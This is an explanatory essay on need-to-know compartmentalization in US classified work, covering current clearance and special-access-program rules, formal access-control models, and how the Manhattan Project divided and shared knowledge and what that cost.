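# Need-to-know compartmentalization and its costs to scientific collaboration

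## What does "need to know" add to a security clearance?

Compartmentalization divides secret work so that each person sees only what their task requires. Governments use it in weapons research, intelligence and military planning, and apply it even to people they already trust with secrets. Its modern American form goes back to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Compartmentalization limits how much a spy, a careless employee or a stolen file can give away, but it also stops colleagues from reading each other's work, which is how scientists normally catch mistakes and avoid duplicating effort. AI companies now face a similar trade-off when they decide which employees and outside researchers may use a model or read the documents about it, and for how long.

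In the United States, access to classified information depends on two separate decisions. A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with secrets up to a given level: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in rising order of the damage disclosure would do. Need to know is a finding that the person needs particular information for a particular task.

Once a person has been judged trustworthy enough for a clearance, need to know adds a separate judgement about whether their task requires a particular document. Someone has to make that judgement again whenever the task or the document changes. Suppose a physicist with a Top Secret clearance is developing a coating that makes an aircraft hard to see on radar, and asks for a Secret report on how the coating holds up next to the engine exhaust. The report is classified one level below the physicist's clearance, and nobody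 doubts the physicist's loyalty. The report's custodian still refuses the request, because no official has found that the coating work requires the engine data.

The physicist may well be right that the report would help. But the custodian may not know enough physics to tell, and the physicist can't argue the case well without having read the report.

### The conditions for access

The current rules come from President Obama's Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). A person may see classified information only if an agency head (or a delegate) has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. President Clinton's companion order of 1995, reproduced as vLex's *Access to Classified Information*, sets the same conditions and specifies that the finding of eligibility must follow a background investigation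 and that the need to know must be "demonstrated".

Executive Order 13526 defines need to know as a determination, made within the executive branch, that someone requires specific classified information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. So the person requesting a document doesn't decide whether they need it, and approval for one document doesn't extend to another. According to The IT Law Wiki, officials can waive the requirement for former presidents and vice presidents, historical researchers, and former policy-making officials appointed by a president or vice president. This exception fits the definition fairly well, since these people have no current government task that could require the information.

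The order appears to be still in force in late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), still showed the 2024 version of the directive that applies the order to special access programs, with no amendment. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* described overclassification as among the least addressed failures of government, which suggests there had been no recent overhaul. Officials are, however, starting to change how they mark and release secrets. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a pilot in October 2026 that will use AI to manage classification, and that the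 memo behind it attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures.

Compartmentalization limits what insiders can learn from one another, while secrecy in the everyday sense keeps information from outsiders such as foreign governments, journalists and the public. A government could have either without the other. For example, a laboratory behind a guarded fence where every scientist reads every notebook is secret but not compartmentalized.

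A case from September 2026 shows the difference. *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had removed decades of documents tied to the Secretary of Defense Orders Book from SIPRNet, the network on which defense officials and troops commonly read Secret material. The removal came after *The Washington Post* published senior officers' concerns about the Iran war. The public already had no lawful access to the documents, so the people who lost access were insiders with clearances. It was not immediately clear how this might complicate military planning.

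The argument for restricting what cleared people can see is that a clearance doesn't guarantee its holder will protect secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* opens with WikiLeaks' unauthorized publication of more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. The main source was Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with a valid clearance, so stronger defenses against outsiders would not have prevented the leak. Manning's network account gave access to far more than any one analyst's work required.

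### The rule in formal terms

In the 1970s the American military wanted computers that could hold secrets at several classification levels at once and serve users with different clearances, so someone had to write down the access rule exactly. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled the rule as a set of conditions a machine could check, and Dorothy Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the general mathematics.

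Each document carries a label with two parts: a level *l* and a set of compartments *c*. A compartment is a named body of information open only to people whom an official has individually admitted to it. Each person likewise has a clearance level *L* and a set *C* of the compartments that person has joined. The person may read the document only if

*L* ≥ *l* and *c* ⊆ *C*.

The person's clearance level must be at least as high as the document's, and the person must belong to every compartment on the document's label.

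Let A be the compartment for the coating and B the compartment for the engine. The physicist's label is (Top Secret, {A}) and the report's is (Secret, {A, B}). The physicist's level is high enough, because Top Secret is above Secret, but the physicist may not read the report because {A, B} is not a subset of {A}. The physicist would need admission to B, which no clearance level can replace.

An engineer cleared for (Secret, {A, B}) can read the report but not a Top Secret file on the coating, labelled (Top Secret, {A}), which the physicist reads every day. Neither person outranks the other. With levels alone, a person with a higher clearance can read whatever a person with a lower one can. Adding compartments turns this ranking into what mathematicians call a partial order, in which many pairs of people are not comparable.

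Denning's version shows the effect on joint work clearly. If somebody writes a memo that draws on both the coating file and the engine report, the memo must carry the higher of the two levels and all of the compartments, which makes it (Top Secret, {A, B}). Neither the physicist nor the engineer can read it, although each can read one of its two sources. In conversation, the two of them may discuss only what both may read, which means the lower of their levels and the compartments they share, here (Secret, {A}), and adding more people can restrict the discussion further.

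Some arithmetic gives a feel for the size of this. Imagine a program with ten compartments in which each scientist belongs to three, picked at random. Two such scientists will have no compartment in common about 29% of the time, and will share all three only once in 120. Some errors show up only when a reader compares the contents of two compartments. Ten compartments make 45 pairs, and a scientist with three compartments covers three of those pairs, so it would take at least 15 carefully placed scientists to give every pair even one reader. A single person admitted to all ten covers all 45. Such a person is a hub: a director, coordinator or system administrator with access to many or all compartments. Compartmentalized programs lean on hubs for exactly this reason, and a hub is also the worst person for the program to lose to a foreign intelligence service. (Real programs don't hand out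 compartments at random, of course. People who work on neighbouring problems tend to share them, so the true figures should be kinder than these wherever the managers have guessed correctly which problems are neighbours.)

Bell and LaPadula also needed a rule for writing. Without one, a person could read the engine report and paste it into a file labelled only {A}. Their model forbids a user working at one label from writing to anything with a lower label. This blocks leaks, including accidental ones, but it also prevents an engineer logged in at {A, B} from sending the physicist a harmless note about the coating without first switching to a lower session or finding a trusted channel that the system exempts.

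The formula represents compartments better than it represents need to know, because a computer compares labels and has no information about anyone's purpose. If a Top Secret document carries no compartment, *c* is the empty set, and everyone with a Top Secret clearance passes. The executive order still applies, but whoever holds the document has to judge each requester's need, and a busy custodian may not look very hard. Bell and LaPadula allowed for these individual decisions with a separate table of which user may open which file. With a compartment, an official decides once, in advance and on the record, that a person needs a whole body of information, and guards and machines can enforce that decision from then on.

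In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) treat the military's need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege, one of their eight design principles for computer security. Under least privilege, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. The principle is meant to guard against accidents as much as spies. An error does less damage when the person or program that makes it has less access, and investigators have fewer people and programs to check when something goes wrong.

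Least privilege depends on someone being able to say beforehand what a job needs. That is a reasonable expectation for a payroll program, but in research often nobody knows yet, and most of the drawbacks of compartmentalization stem from this.

### How the Pentagon creates a special access program

A special access program, or SAP, is a classified program with access limits beyond those normal for its classification level. *Special Access Program Policy*, a Department of Defense directive that took effect on September 12, 2024, governs SAPs. Officials may use SAP protection only when a statute requires it or when they find that specific information is exceptionally threatened or vulnerable and that ordinary security for its classification level is not enough.

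Few people can make that finding. Executive Order 13526 reserves the creation of SAPs, unless the president authorizes someone else, to the Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, and the principal deputy of each. Inside the Pentagon the procedure comes from a companion instruction of the same date, the Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). It runs roughly like this:

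1. The head of a military department or another designated official asks the Pentagon's SAP central office to open a project. The office gives it a number and a temporary home.
2. Within 45 days that official submits a plan. It has to describe the sensitive information in plain language, explain why ordinary controls would fail, propose a type of SAP, and give criteria for eventually shutting the protection down.
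3. A working group of SAP office directors from across the department reviews the plan. It can recommend that the information join an existing SAP, that the department create a new one, or that the project end.
4. The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides if the information is "new and novel" or needs a new top-level grouping. The director of the central office can approve lesser cases.
5. If 210 days pass with no decision and no waiver, the project goes to termination automatically.

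The structure has "umbrellas" at the top, which contain compartments, which in turn contain sub-compartments. The stated preference is to put new information into an existing SAP that holds similar material, and the instruction describes additions of umbrellas or compartments as "rare". A department that follows this policy limits the number of possible compartments in the formula, which makes it more likely that two people doing related work share one.

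SAPs also differ in how secret their existence is. Officials admit that an acknowledged SAP exists but keep its details (technologies, materials, techniques) classified. They do not confirm that an unacknowledged SAP exists to anyone without authorization. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has exempted from the normal reporting to Congress, and it has tighter access controls.

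A physicist who lacks access to a program's compartment can at least ask to join if the program is acknowledged. If the program is unacknowledged, the physicist doesn't know there is anything to ask for, so somebody already inside has to notice that the physicist would be useful.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is US intelligence on sources and methods, which the Director of National Intelligence protects through a separate set of compartments. A person with a Top Secret clearance can read SCI only after an official admits that person to the relevant compartment, but SCI is not a fourth level above Top Secret. Because the two systems are so closely related, a Pentagon under secretary makes sure their programs don't end up with the same names.

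### Nomination and reading in

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a person gains access to a SAP only after a determination that the person has a valid need to know, holds the necessary clearance, meets the personnel security requirements, and "will contribute to program execution or oversight". The last condition concerns what the person would do for the program, not how the program's information would help the person's other work. The physicist wants the engine data to improve the coating, which on a narrow reading does not contribute to the engine program.

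The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* sets out the detailed steps for gaining access to a program. It took effect on January 17, 2025, replacing a 2015 manual, and is the main change to the rules since the 2024 directive. Someone who already has access to the program must nominate the candidate and write a justification. The candidate fills in a security questionnaire and explains every "yes" on it. A trained reviewer checks the file against the clearance databases and can recommend a closer look, but cannot disqualify anyone. Program and security officials then check the candidate's need to know and record whether they agree. Last, a designated approver decides, and may refuse because the candidate is ineligible, has no need to know, or poses a particular risk to the program. Any refusal must include written reasons.

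An approved candidate must sign an agreement before being "read in", the insiders' term for being briefed on the program's critical information and how to protect it. The candidate also accepts that they may be given random counterintelligence polygraph tests. Refusing one leads to immediate suspension, though a polygraph may not be the only basis for granting or denying access. Security staff debrief the person when the work ends, or when the person is posted elsewhere for more than 180 days, unless the need to know continues at the new location. The signatory remains bound to silence unless the government grants a written release.

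People in at least one service have less protection against losing access than they did a year ago. The manual gives people the right to request reconsideration of a final decision that affects their SAP access. In early 2026 the Air Force stopped holding hearings, in person or online, for appeals against SAP denials, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for ‘Special Access Program’ appeals*. One person who spoke to Federal News Network (2026) about the change expected people to become "more conservative" about anything that might endanger their access, as they were in the 1960s and 1970s. If that is right, the change could make people inside these programs more careful about whom they talk to, even though it doesn't alter the rules on what they may say.

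### Limits on numbers

The 2024 directive limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary". To enforce this, SAP offices may set quotas or create fixed slots called billets that tie access to a particular post in a particular organization. Under the manual, security officers and the staff who run a program's computers count against the total. A reserve officer who also works for a contractor on the same program takes up two billets, one for each role.

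Under a quota, access no longer depends only on the merits of each candidate's case. If all forty billets are filled, a forty-first candidate with a valid need to know must still wait until somebody leaves or a manager wins approval for another billet.

The Pentagon's policy-makers clearly know that this can go too far, because the 2024 rules contain two standards of need to know. For Joint Force Integration SAPs, which the department means to share more widely, approvers must consider whether a candidate could "facilitate collaboration and innovation" across separate but related programs. For the more restricted Strategic Enabler SAPs, under the department's instruction, approvers must not consider this. The 2025 manual makes the same distinction. Someone who already has access to one Joint Force Integration SAP can use that record to enter another, given a validated need to know and a clean,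 recent questionnaire. This does not apply to Strategic Enabler SAPs.

The physicist's chances of seeing the engine report therefore depend on which category compartment B belongs to. If it belongs to the first, the approver has to weigh the argument that access would help two programs learn from each other, but in the second that argument carries no weight, even if it is true.

The rules also allow some people access to many programs at once. A person admitted to a special access program (SAP) normally gets access to everything beneath it, so admission to an umbrella program includes its compartments. Each year the director of the central SAP office asks the Deputy Secretary of Defense to approve the list of posts whose holders get access to all Defense Department SAPs. The director can also designate portfolios that give one person access to a large number of programs.

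### Reports to Congress

Officials who keep a program secret from most of the Pentagon could easily keep it secret from Congress too, and a 1987 law is meant to prevent that. The law, now 10 U.S.C. 119 (*Special access programs*), requires the Secretary of Defense to report the total budget request for SAPs to the defense committees by March 1 each year. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, with their defense subcommittees. The report must also give a brief description of each program, its major milestones, its costs so far and its projected costs.

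A separate report, due by February 1, covers new SAPs. The Secretary must justify each one and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. The second requirement is aimed at a weakness specific to compartments, since two teams that can't see each other's work may spend years building the same thing. No SAP may begin until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.

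The Secretary may leave information out of these reports, case by case, on a finding that including it would harm national security. The information then goes to the chair and senior minority member of each committee instead. This provision is the legal basis for waived SAPs. Under the Pentagon's instruction, only the chair, senior minority member, staff directors and one security manager of each defense or intelligence committee may have access to waived programs within that committee's jurisdiction, unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary approves others. All members of those committees can have access to unwaived SAPs within their committee's jurisdiction. Members' personal staff can have no access, so legislators have to rely on a few committee aides on these programs.

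Congress has since extended nearly the same reporting duties to programs under need-to-know controls less strict than those of a full SAP, in the neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*. In December 2021, it also barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs, including SAPs, within the committees' jurisdiction.

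Auditors get access on narrower terms. Pentagon officials may admit staff of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, but only for specific projects. Unless a law already requires the audit, the director of the central office must first consult the leaders of the defense committees.

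## How was knowledge divided inside the Manhattan Project?

Later secret programs took many of their procedures from the Manhattan Project, but physicists began restricting information about the atom before the Army was involved. Early in 1939 they realized that a splitting uranium nucleus might release enough neutrons to split other nuclei, making a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) recounts how one group tried that spring to restrict what physicists published about chain reactions. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history, the effort came from refugee physicists in the United States, and American scientists at first declined to join them. The outbreak of war changed many minds, and in April 1940 a division of the National Research Council set up a committee that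 persuaded most scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission.

At first, the physicists kept their results from German readers but did not limit what they told each other. Compartmentalization began with government sponsorship. In June 1940 the federal Committee on Uranium became part of the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which expected to work mostly for the Army and Navy and adopted security rules to match theirs. Its subcommittees had to compartmentalize information strictly, classify all sensitive material and obtain a clearance for every employee. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which took over the uranium work in November 1941, copied most of this system.

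Vannevar Bush, who ran the OSRD, was willing to admit people whom the military distrusted. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes a February 1942 letter in which Bush overrode the Navy's refusal to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission. The Navy had objected to petitions that Compton had signed. Bush reasoned that a physicist who already understood the subject was less likely to spread it from inside the project, bound by an oath and under observation, than from outside. If the work came close to practical results, he thought, it might be wise to bring in nearly every American physicist with background knowledge. Compartments suit this policy because a director can admit a distrusted person without showing them everything.

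In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorized the bomb program in a short note that also required "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read this as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret project. The Pentagon now calls such programs "unacknowledged".

### Groves's rule

The Army took over the work during 1942 and ran it through a new engineering command, the Manhattan District. General Leslie Groves, who led the project from that September, wrote afterwards that compartmentalization was "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The District's regulations allowed people to have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. The regulations also required managers to organize employees into small teams, each on its own phase of the work, and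 to forbid the teams to inspect or discuss the other teams' work.

Groves applied the rule even to members of Congress, officers and the executive branch, none of whom could have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". Executive Order 13526 separates need from status in the same way today.

Looking back, Groves also believed that the rule had sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. Many of his scientists believed the opposite, but Groves was overseeing more than the science. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical components. Most of his workforce was building and running factories, where telling workers only about their own tasks did little harm. Deciding in advance what people needed to know caused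 problems mainly in the laboratories.

### How the District enforced it

Under the OSRD, compartments had applied mainly to research. The Army extended them to nearly everything. The National Counterintelligence Center lists several of the methods:

- The District broke up the blueprints of the production plants and distributed the parts so that no recipient could see much of the whole.
- Orders for equipment specified that a company must not make and assemble an item in the same place.
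- Once the plants were ready to start, their managers divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that none could easily guess the purpose.
- Security staff gave code names to sites, materials and the better-known scientists. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had a similar arrangement for purchasing. Its official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), explains that someone who knew what the laboratory was buying, and how much of it, might work out the project's nature and progress. A purchasing office in Los Angeles therefore received the goods and sent them on.

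Distance also helped divide knowledge, because the District built its three largest sites far apart: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium; Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium; and Los Alamos. Nobody could travel from one to another without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Within a site, badge colors showed how much a person was allowed to know. Construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers generally wore red or blue badges and heard only about their own tasks. Senior scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the project was meant to produce an atomic bomb.

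Most workers knew only about the activity at their own site, and most couldn't have said exactly what their own building made. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, which separated the uranium isotope needed for a bomb, officials gave employees a false but plausible account of the process and its product, and told them it was being shared only to help them do their jobs. Because the security staff couldn't explain what was at stake, they had to ask people to keep quiet out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

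### Who knew the whole

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Groves the only person who knew about the entire project. He was probably the only one who knew about every plant, laboratory, contract and intelligence report. But the senior officials on two small committees, the Military Policy Committee and the Top Policy Group, knew the whole project in outline because Groves briefed them regularly.

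Below Groves, a few scientists worked across several compartments. Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, suggested to an OSRD committee in December 1942 that it might be wise to have more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had this freedom inside his own laboratory but not across the project. He did not have permission until November 1943 to visit the Oak Ridge plants, which were to supply the uranium for his bomb.

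Groves chose the people who connected the project's compartments for their usefulness, even when their clearances were in doubt. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves appointed him in February 1943. He had given money to Communist-supported causes in the 1930s, and several people close to him were or had been Communists. In June an Army counterintelligence officer, Boris Pash, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. Groves had him cleared the following month anyway, because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project".

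Congress was not told about the project as long as money already set aside for the War Department could fund it. By early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties. On February 18 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met three leaders of the House. Four senators received a similar briefing in June. These seven legislators then helped get the money approved without telling the great majority of their colleagues what it was for. The leaders of today's defense committees have a comparable position with waived special access programs, but a statute now defines it.

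Albert Engel of Michigan, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, refused to take this on trust. In February 1945 he wrote to Stimson that he had heard "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin", and he threatened to oppose the budget and raise his concerns publicly. Wellerstein describes the outcome as a victory for secrecy, in which Stimson held firm and Engel gave in. The National Counterintelligence Center describes more of a bargain, in which Engel dropped his objections in return for a promised visit to some outlying installations. In May he and four other committee members spent two days inspecting the Tennessee works with Groves as their guide.

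### Written agreements between laboratories

The laboratories depended on each other's results, so the District let them exchange information, generally under written agreements that specified what two sites could share and how. For anything an agreement didn't cover, the project's leaders had to apply to Groves or to the district engineer, who managed the District day to day.

Chicago and Los Alamos badly needed such an agreement. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago was working out how to make plutonium in nuclear reactors, then called "piles", and knew more than anyone about the metal's chemistry. Los Alamos had to turn that metal into a weapon. In May 1943, a committee that Groves had appointed to review Los Alamos noticed that its scientists had learned of a possible bomb material, uranium hydride, "somewhat by accident", and asked for more systematic contact with the rest of the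 project.

Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer settled the terms in June. Compton and Oppenheimer had both run into trouble over their own clearances. The terms below combine accounts by Hawkins and colleagues and by the National Counterintelligence Center.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Chemistry, metallurgy and certain nuclear properties of fissionable and other materials | Named representatives could exchange information by letter or report, or when those from Los Alamos visited Chicago |
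| When experimental amounts of uranium-235 and plutonium would be needed and available | The same named representatives could discuss it |
| Estimated dates for large-scale production | Three members of Los Alamos could receive them |
| Comparison of when bomb-sized amounts would be needed and when they would be available | No exchange |
| Design and operation of production piles; design of weapons | No exchange |
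| The most sensitive permitted matters, and doubtful cases | Only through a visit to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a designated group leader |
| Specific matters that other Los Alamos staff wanted to discuss in Chicago | Special permission from Groves's office |

The ban on comparing production schedules makes sense as security. Anyone who knew when Los Alamos would be ready for bomb-sized quantities of fissile material, and when the plants could deliver them, could estimate roughly when the United States would have a bomb.

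The negotiators' general test was that an exchange had to "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". Read literally, this is stricter than need to know, because it would rule out sharing a measurement that Los Alamos required but that did nothing for Chicago. The negotiators can't have applied it quite so literally, since they allowed the exchange of delivery dates for experimental material, which surely mattered more to Los Alamos. Still, whoever wanted to share information had to justify it. The physicist Richard Tolman, Groves's own scientific adviser, worried that the rules were "not quite as liberal as may later prove warranted".

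Contacts with agencies outside the Manhattan District were narrower still. These agencies had much of the information the Los Alamos ordnance engineers wanted about guns, explosives and detonators, but they were not supposed to learn the laboratory's purpose or even that it existed. The engineers wrote from blind addresses, gave out a Denver telephone number and carried NDRC identity cards, while Tolman's office at the NDRC collected reports for them. The agencies could therefore supply information without learning who wanted it, but without knowing that, they could not suggest a better report.

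British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the Americans had already divided the work too finely to be efficient, and they soon found their hosts citing compartmentalization as a convenient reason to withhold information from them. In November 1942, Oppenheimer wrote to Rudolf Peierls, a physicist on the British project, to compare the two countries' theories of the bomb, but he had to leave out the deuterium bomb, an early idea for a hydrogen bomb.

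### Why Los Alamos was different

Inside Los Alamos, scientists could discuss nearly all of this with each other. According to Hawkins and colleagues, this was because designing the bomb required research in a field that physicists had explored only in outline. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers had to solve problems together, and nobody could foresee many of those problems until the work was well under way. The design also had to be ready by the time the plants had produced enough explosive material. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had worked in other war laboratories, disliked the effects of compartmentalization there, and strongly opposed having it again.

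The military still needed to protect its secrets, so the scientists accepted stricter limits than usual on contact with the outside world in exchange for free discussion inside the laboratory. This is a large part of why the laboratory was on a remote mesa. As director, Oppenheimer also took charge of security policy, with an Army intelligence officer to advise him. This guaranteed that no soldier would control what one scientist told another.

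David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had been the laboratory's security agent, and he naturally presents the trade as sensible. Wellerstein puts more weight on the Army's motives, arguing that officials created the isolated laboratory because they feared that universities leaked information and were hard to control. The two explanations are compatible, since a fenced laboratory on a mesa served both purposes.

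Security rules severely limited the laboratory's contact with the outside. The laboratory sat inside a fenced technical area within a fenced and guarded Army post. Until the fall of 1944, staff could leave a small local area or have contact with acquaintances outside the project only on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. In 1943 a rumor spread that somebody was secretly opening letters. Oppenheimer protested to Groves's office, and Groves ordered an investigation, which found nothing. Many members of the laboratory then asked for official censorship of the mail, which began that December.

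### The colloquium

Information moved through Los Alamos in several ways. A Governing Board of senior staff used the latest nuclear measurements to set requirements for the engineers and chemists. A Coordinating Council of group leaders and their superiors heard reports from across the laboratory, and the divisions and groups held their own seminars. At a weekly colloquium open to every "staff member", speakers discussed the problems and progress of the whole laboratory.

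The colloquium plainly broke Groves's rule. A metallurgist who spent the week casting uranium did not strictly need to hear how the physicists were counting neutrons. Both of Groves's objections to open discussion applied, because the meetings let people satisfy their curiosity about work that wasn't theirs, and anyone who went regularly would end up with a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the colloquium looked like the greatest security hazard of all the laboratory's channels and was the hardest to justify on narrowly technical grounds. They defend it mainly for strengthening the laboratory's sense of common effort and responsibility. They say its purpose was to give staff the full picture, so holding back any essential science would have defeated it.

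The laboratory compromised on who could attend technical discussions and on what speakers said there. On June 21, 1943, the same month as the Chicago agreement, Oppenheimer issued a memo on the dissemination of information, which Wellerstein describes as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted and the compartments that Groves demanded. For this purpose, a staff member was someone with a scientific degree or equivalent training in their field of work, whom the laboratory presumed able to contribute to or benefit from a general technical discussion. Staff members had unrestricted access to classified information, and the Coordinating Council was responsible for drawing up the criteria for who qualified. Speakers could usually avoid matters of little scientific interest but great military value, and where they couldn't, they sometimes left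 out the numbers.

The laboratory still restricted information internally, but by training and position instead of by task. A chemist and a theoretical physicist could tell each other almost anything, but a clerk or machinist in the same building did not have that right. Most of the Army officers who ran the post knew little about the laboratory's work. The University of California held the contract but had no say in technical policy, because the security rules kept its officials out of those discussions.

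Foreigners could also hold staff status. After Roosevelt and Churchill agreed on closer cooperation in 1943, British scientists joined nearly every division of the laboratory, including Klaus Fuchs, who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

Edward Condon, a prominent American physicist from Westinghouse who had come to help Oppenheimer run Los Alamos, found even that laboratory too closed. He left in the spring of 1943 after about a month, before Oppenheimer had issued his memo. Condon wrote that the project's security policy depressed him, and that working under it meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

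## What did the divisions cost the Manhattan Project?

Condon resigned after a month at Los Alamos, too early to see whether he was right about how the security policy would affect the work. No parallel project built the bomb under looser rules, so his prediction can't be tested directly. Historians have to rely on a handful of episodes in which a rule kept one group from sharing information that another group needed.

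Such an episode could waste a lot of effort without delaying the bomb. A delay in one task delays the whole project only if the rest of the work is waiting for it. For much of the war the Manhattan Project was waiting for uranium-235 and plutonium, the two materials that could power a bomb, so a month lost at the plants that made them mattered more than a month lost almost anywhere else.

### Condon's complaint

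According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Condon concluded that he would be more use to the war effort back at Westinghouse. His letter objected to "internal compartmentalization", by which he probably meant the barriers between Los Alamos and other project sites such as Chicago. Discussion within Los Alamos was the freest in the project, and during his short stay Condon himself had written up the lectures in which the physicist Robert Serber told new arrivals most of what anyone then knew about designing a bomb. In the weeks after the June 1943 exchange rules took effect, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller also worried that Los Alamos was poorly connected to the other sites doing related work.

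The letter is good evidence of why Condon left, or at least of his stated reason, but poor evidence of delay. The laboratory lost an experienced physicist who was supposed to help run it, but it is hard to point to any work that ran late as a result. Oppenheimer did much of the diplomacy himself. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)*, Manley, one of Oppenheimer's principal assistants, called him "a pretty good barrier" between Groves and the scientists. Manley remembered the friction with the Army as mostly about things like housing and the camp store.

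### Uranium and water at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, people about to handle enriched uranium in bulk did not know how easily they could start a chain reaction by accident.

Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction when, on average, at least one neutron from each splitting nucleus splits another. The smallest amount that can do this is the critical mass, which depends heavily on what surrounds the uranium. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus very fast, but in water they collide with hydrogen and slow down, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 nuclei. Uranium dissolved in water can therefore go critical with a small fraction of the amount that a lump of metal would need.

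Richard Feynman, who was a young theorist at Los Alamos during the war, recalled decades later in *Los Alamos From Below* that Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required ("20 kilograms or whatever it was"). They thought the uranium plant was safe because it would never hold that much at once. They had not allowed for water, which by Feynman's account cut the amount needed for a chain reaction to a hundredth.

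His figure was on the high side, but the danger was real. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) describes LOPO, a small reactor built at Los Alamos that ran on a solution of uranium sulfate, with the uranium enriched to 14 percent. LOPO needed less than 600 grams of uranium-235, about a thirty-fifth of 20 kilograms, partly because a thick layer of beryllium oxide reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution.

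According to Feynman, Los Alamos discovered the problem by luck. Chemists at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even though Los Alamos sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, who led a group of experimental physicists at Los Alamos, said the only way to fix this was to go and watch them. The Army refused because its policy was to keep the laboratory's information in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went. Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked, "Won't it explode?"

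Oppenheimer then telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where material would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with both sets of results. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another just behind the wall. The remedies were simply to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes apart.

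The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The colonel looked out of the window for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up their own groups to do the calculations and began redesigning the plants. A list of rules would have covered only the rooms Feynman had walked through, but engineers who understood the reasons for the rules could also check a building that had not yet been built.

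Feynman loved a good story, and his remark that the plant "would have blown up" is an exaggeration. An accidental chain reaction in a vat gives off a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, but it does not explode like a bomb. The outline of his story is still believable. A short biography by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also describes him helping Oak Ridge engineers calculate how to store material safely, though this may come from his own account.

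Technical histories make the Army look less culpable. In a short history reprinted in *Nuclear Criticality Safety* (Schlesser, 1992), Hugh Paxton explains that engineers had to design the wartime plants without guidance on criticality because the measurements had not yet been made. Experimenters were still waiting for enough enriched uranium and plutonium. In early 1946 a team from Oak Ridge went to Los Alamos for some of the earliest experiments. They stacked one-inch cubes of a uranium compound among polyethylene blocks to imitate the deposits that might form inside the gaseous diffusion plant. People connected with the company that ran that plant later maintained that its designers had recognized the danger early on and allowed for it as best they could. Feynman's details, such as the carbon tetrachloride, suggest that he was describing the chemistry of the electromagnetic plant, where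 officials had given the workers a false account of the process.

The main information the rules withheld from Oak Ridge was the general principle about water, which Feynman called "elementary stuff at Los Alamos". Physicists had known since the 1930s that slow neutrons were more effective. The chemists' bosses could have learned that much in an afternoon, without hearing anything about how the bomb worked.

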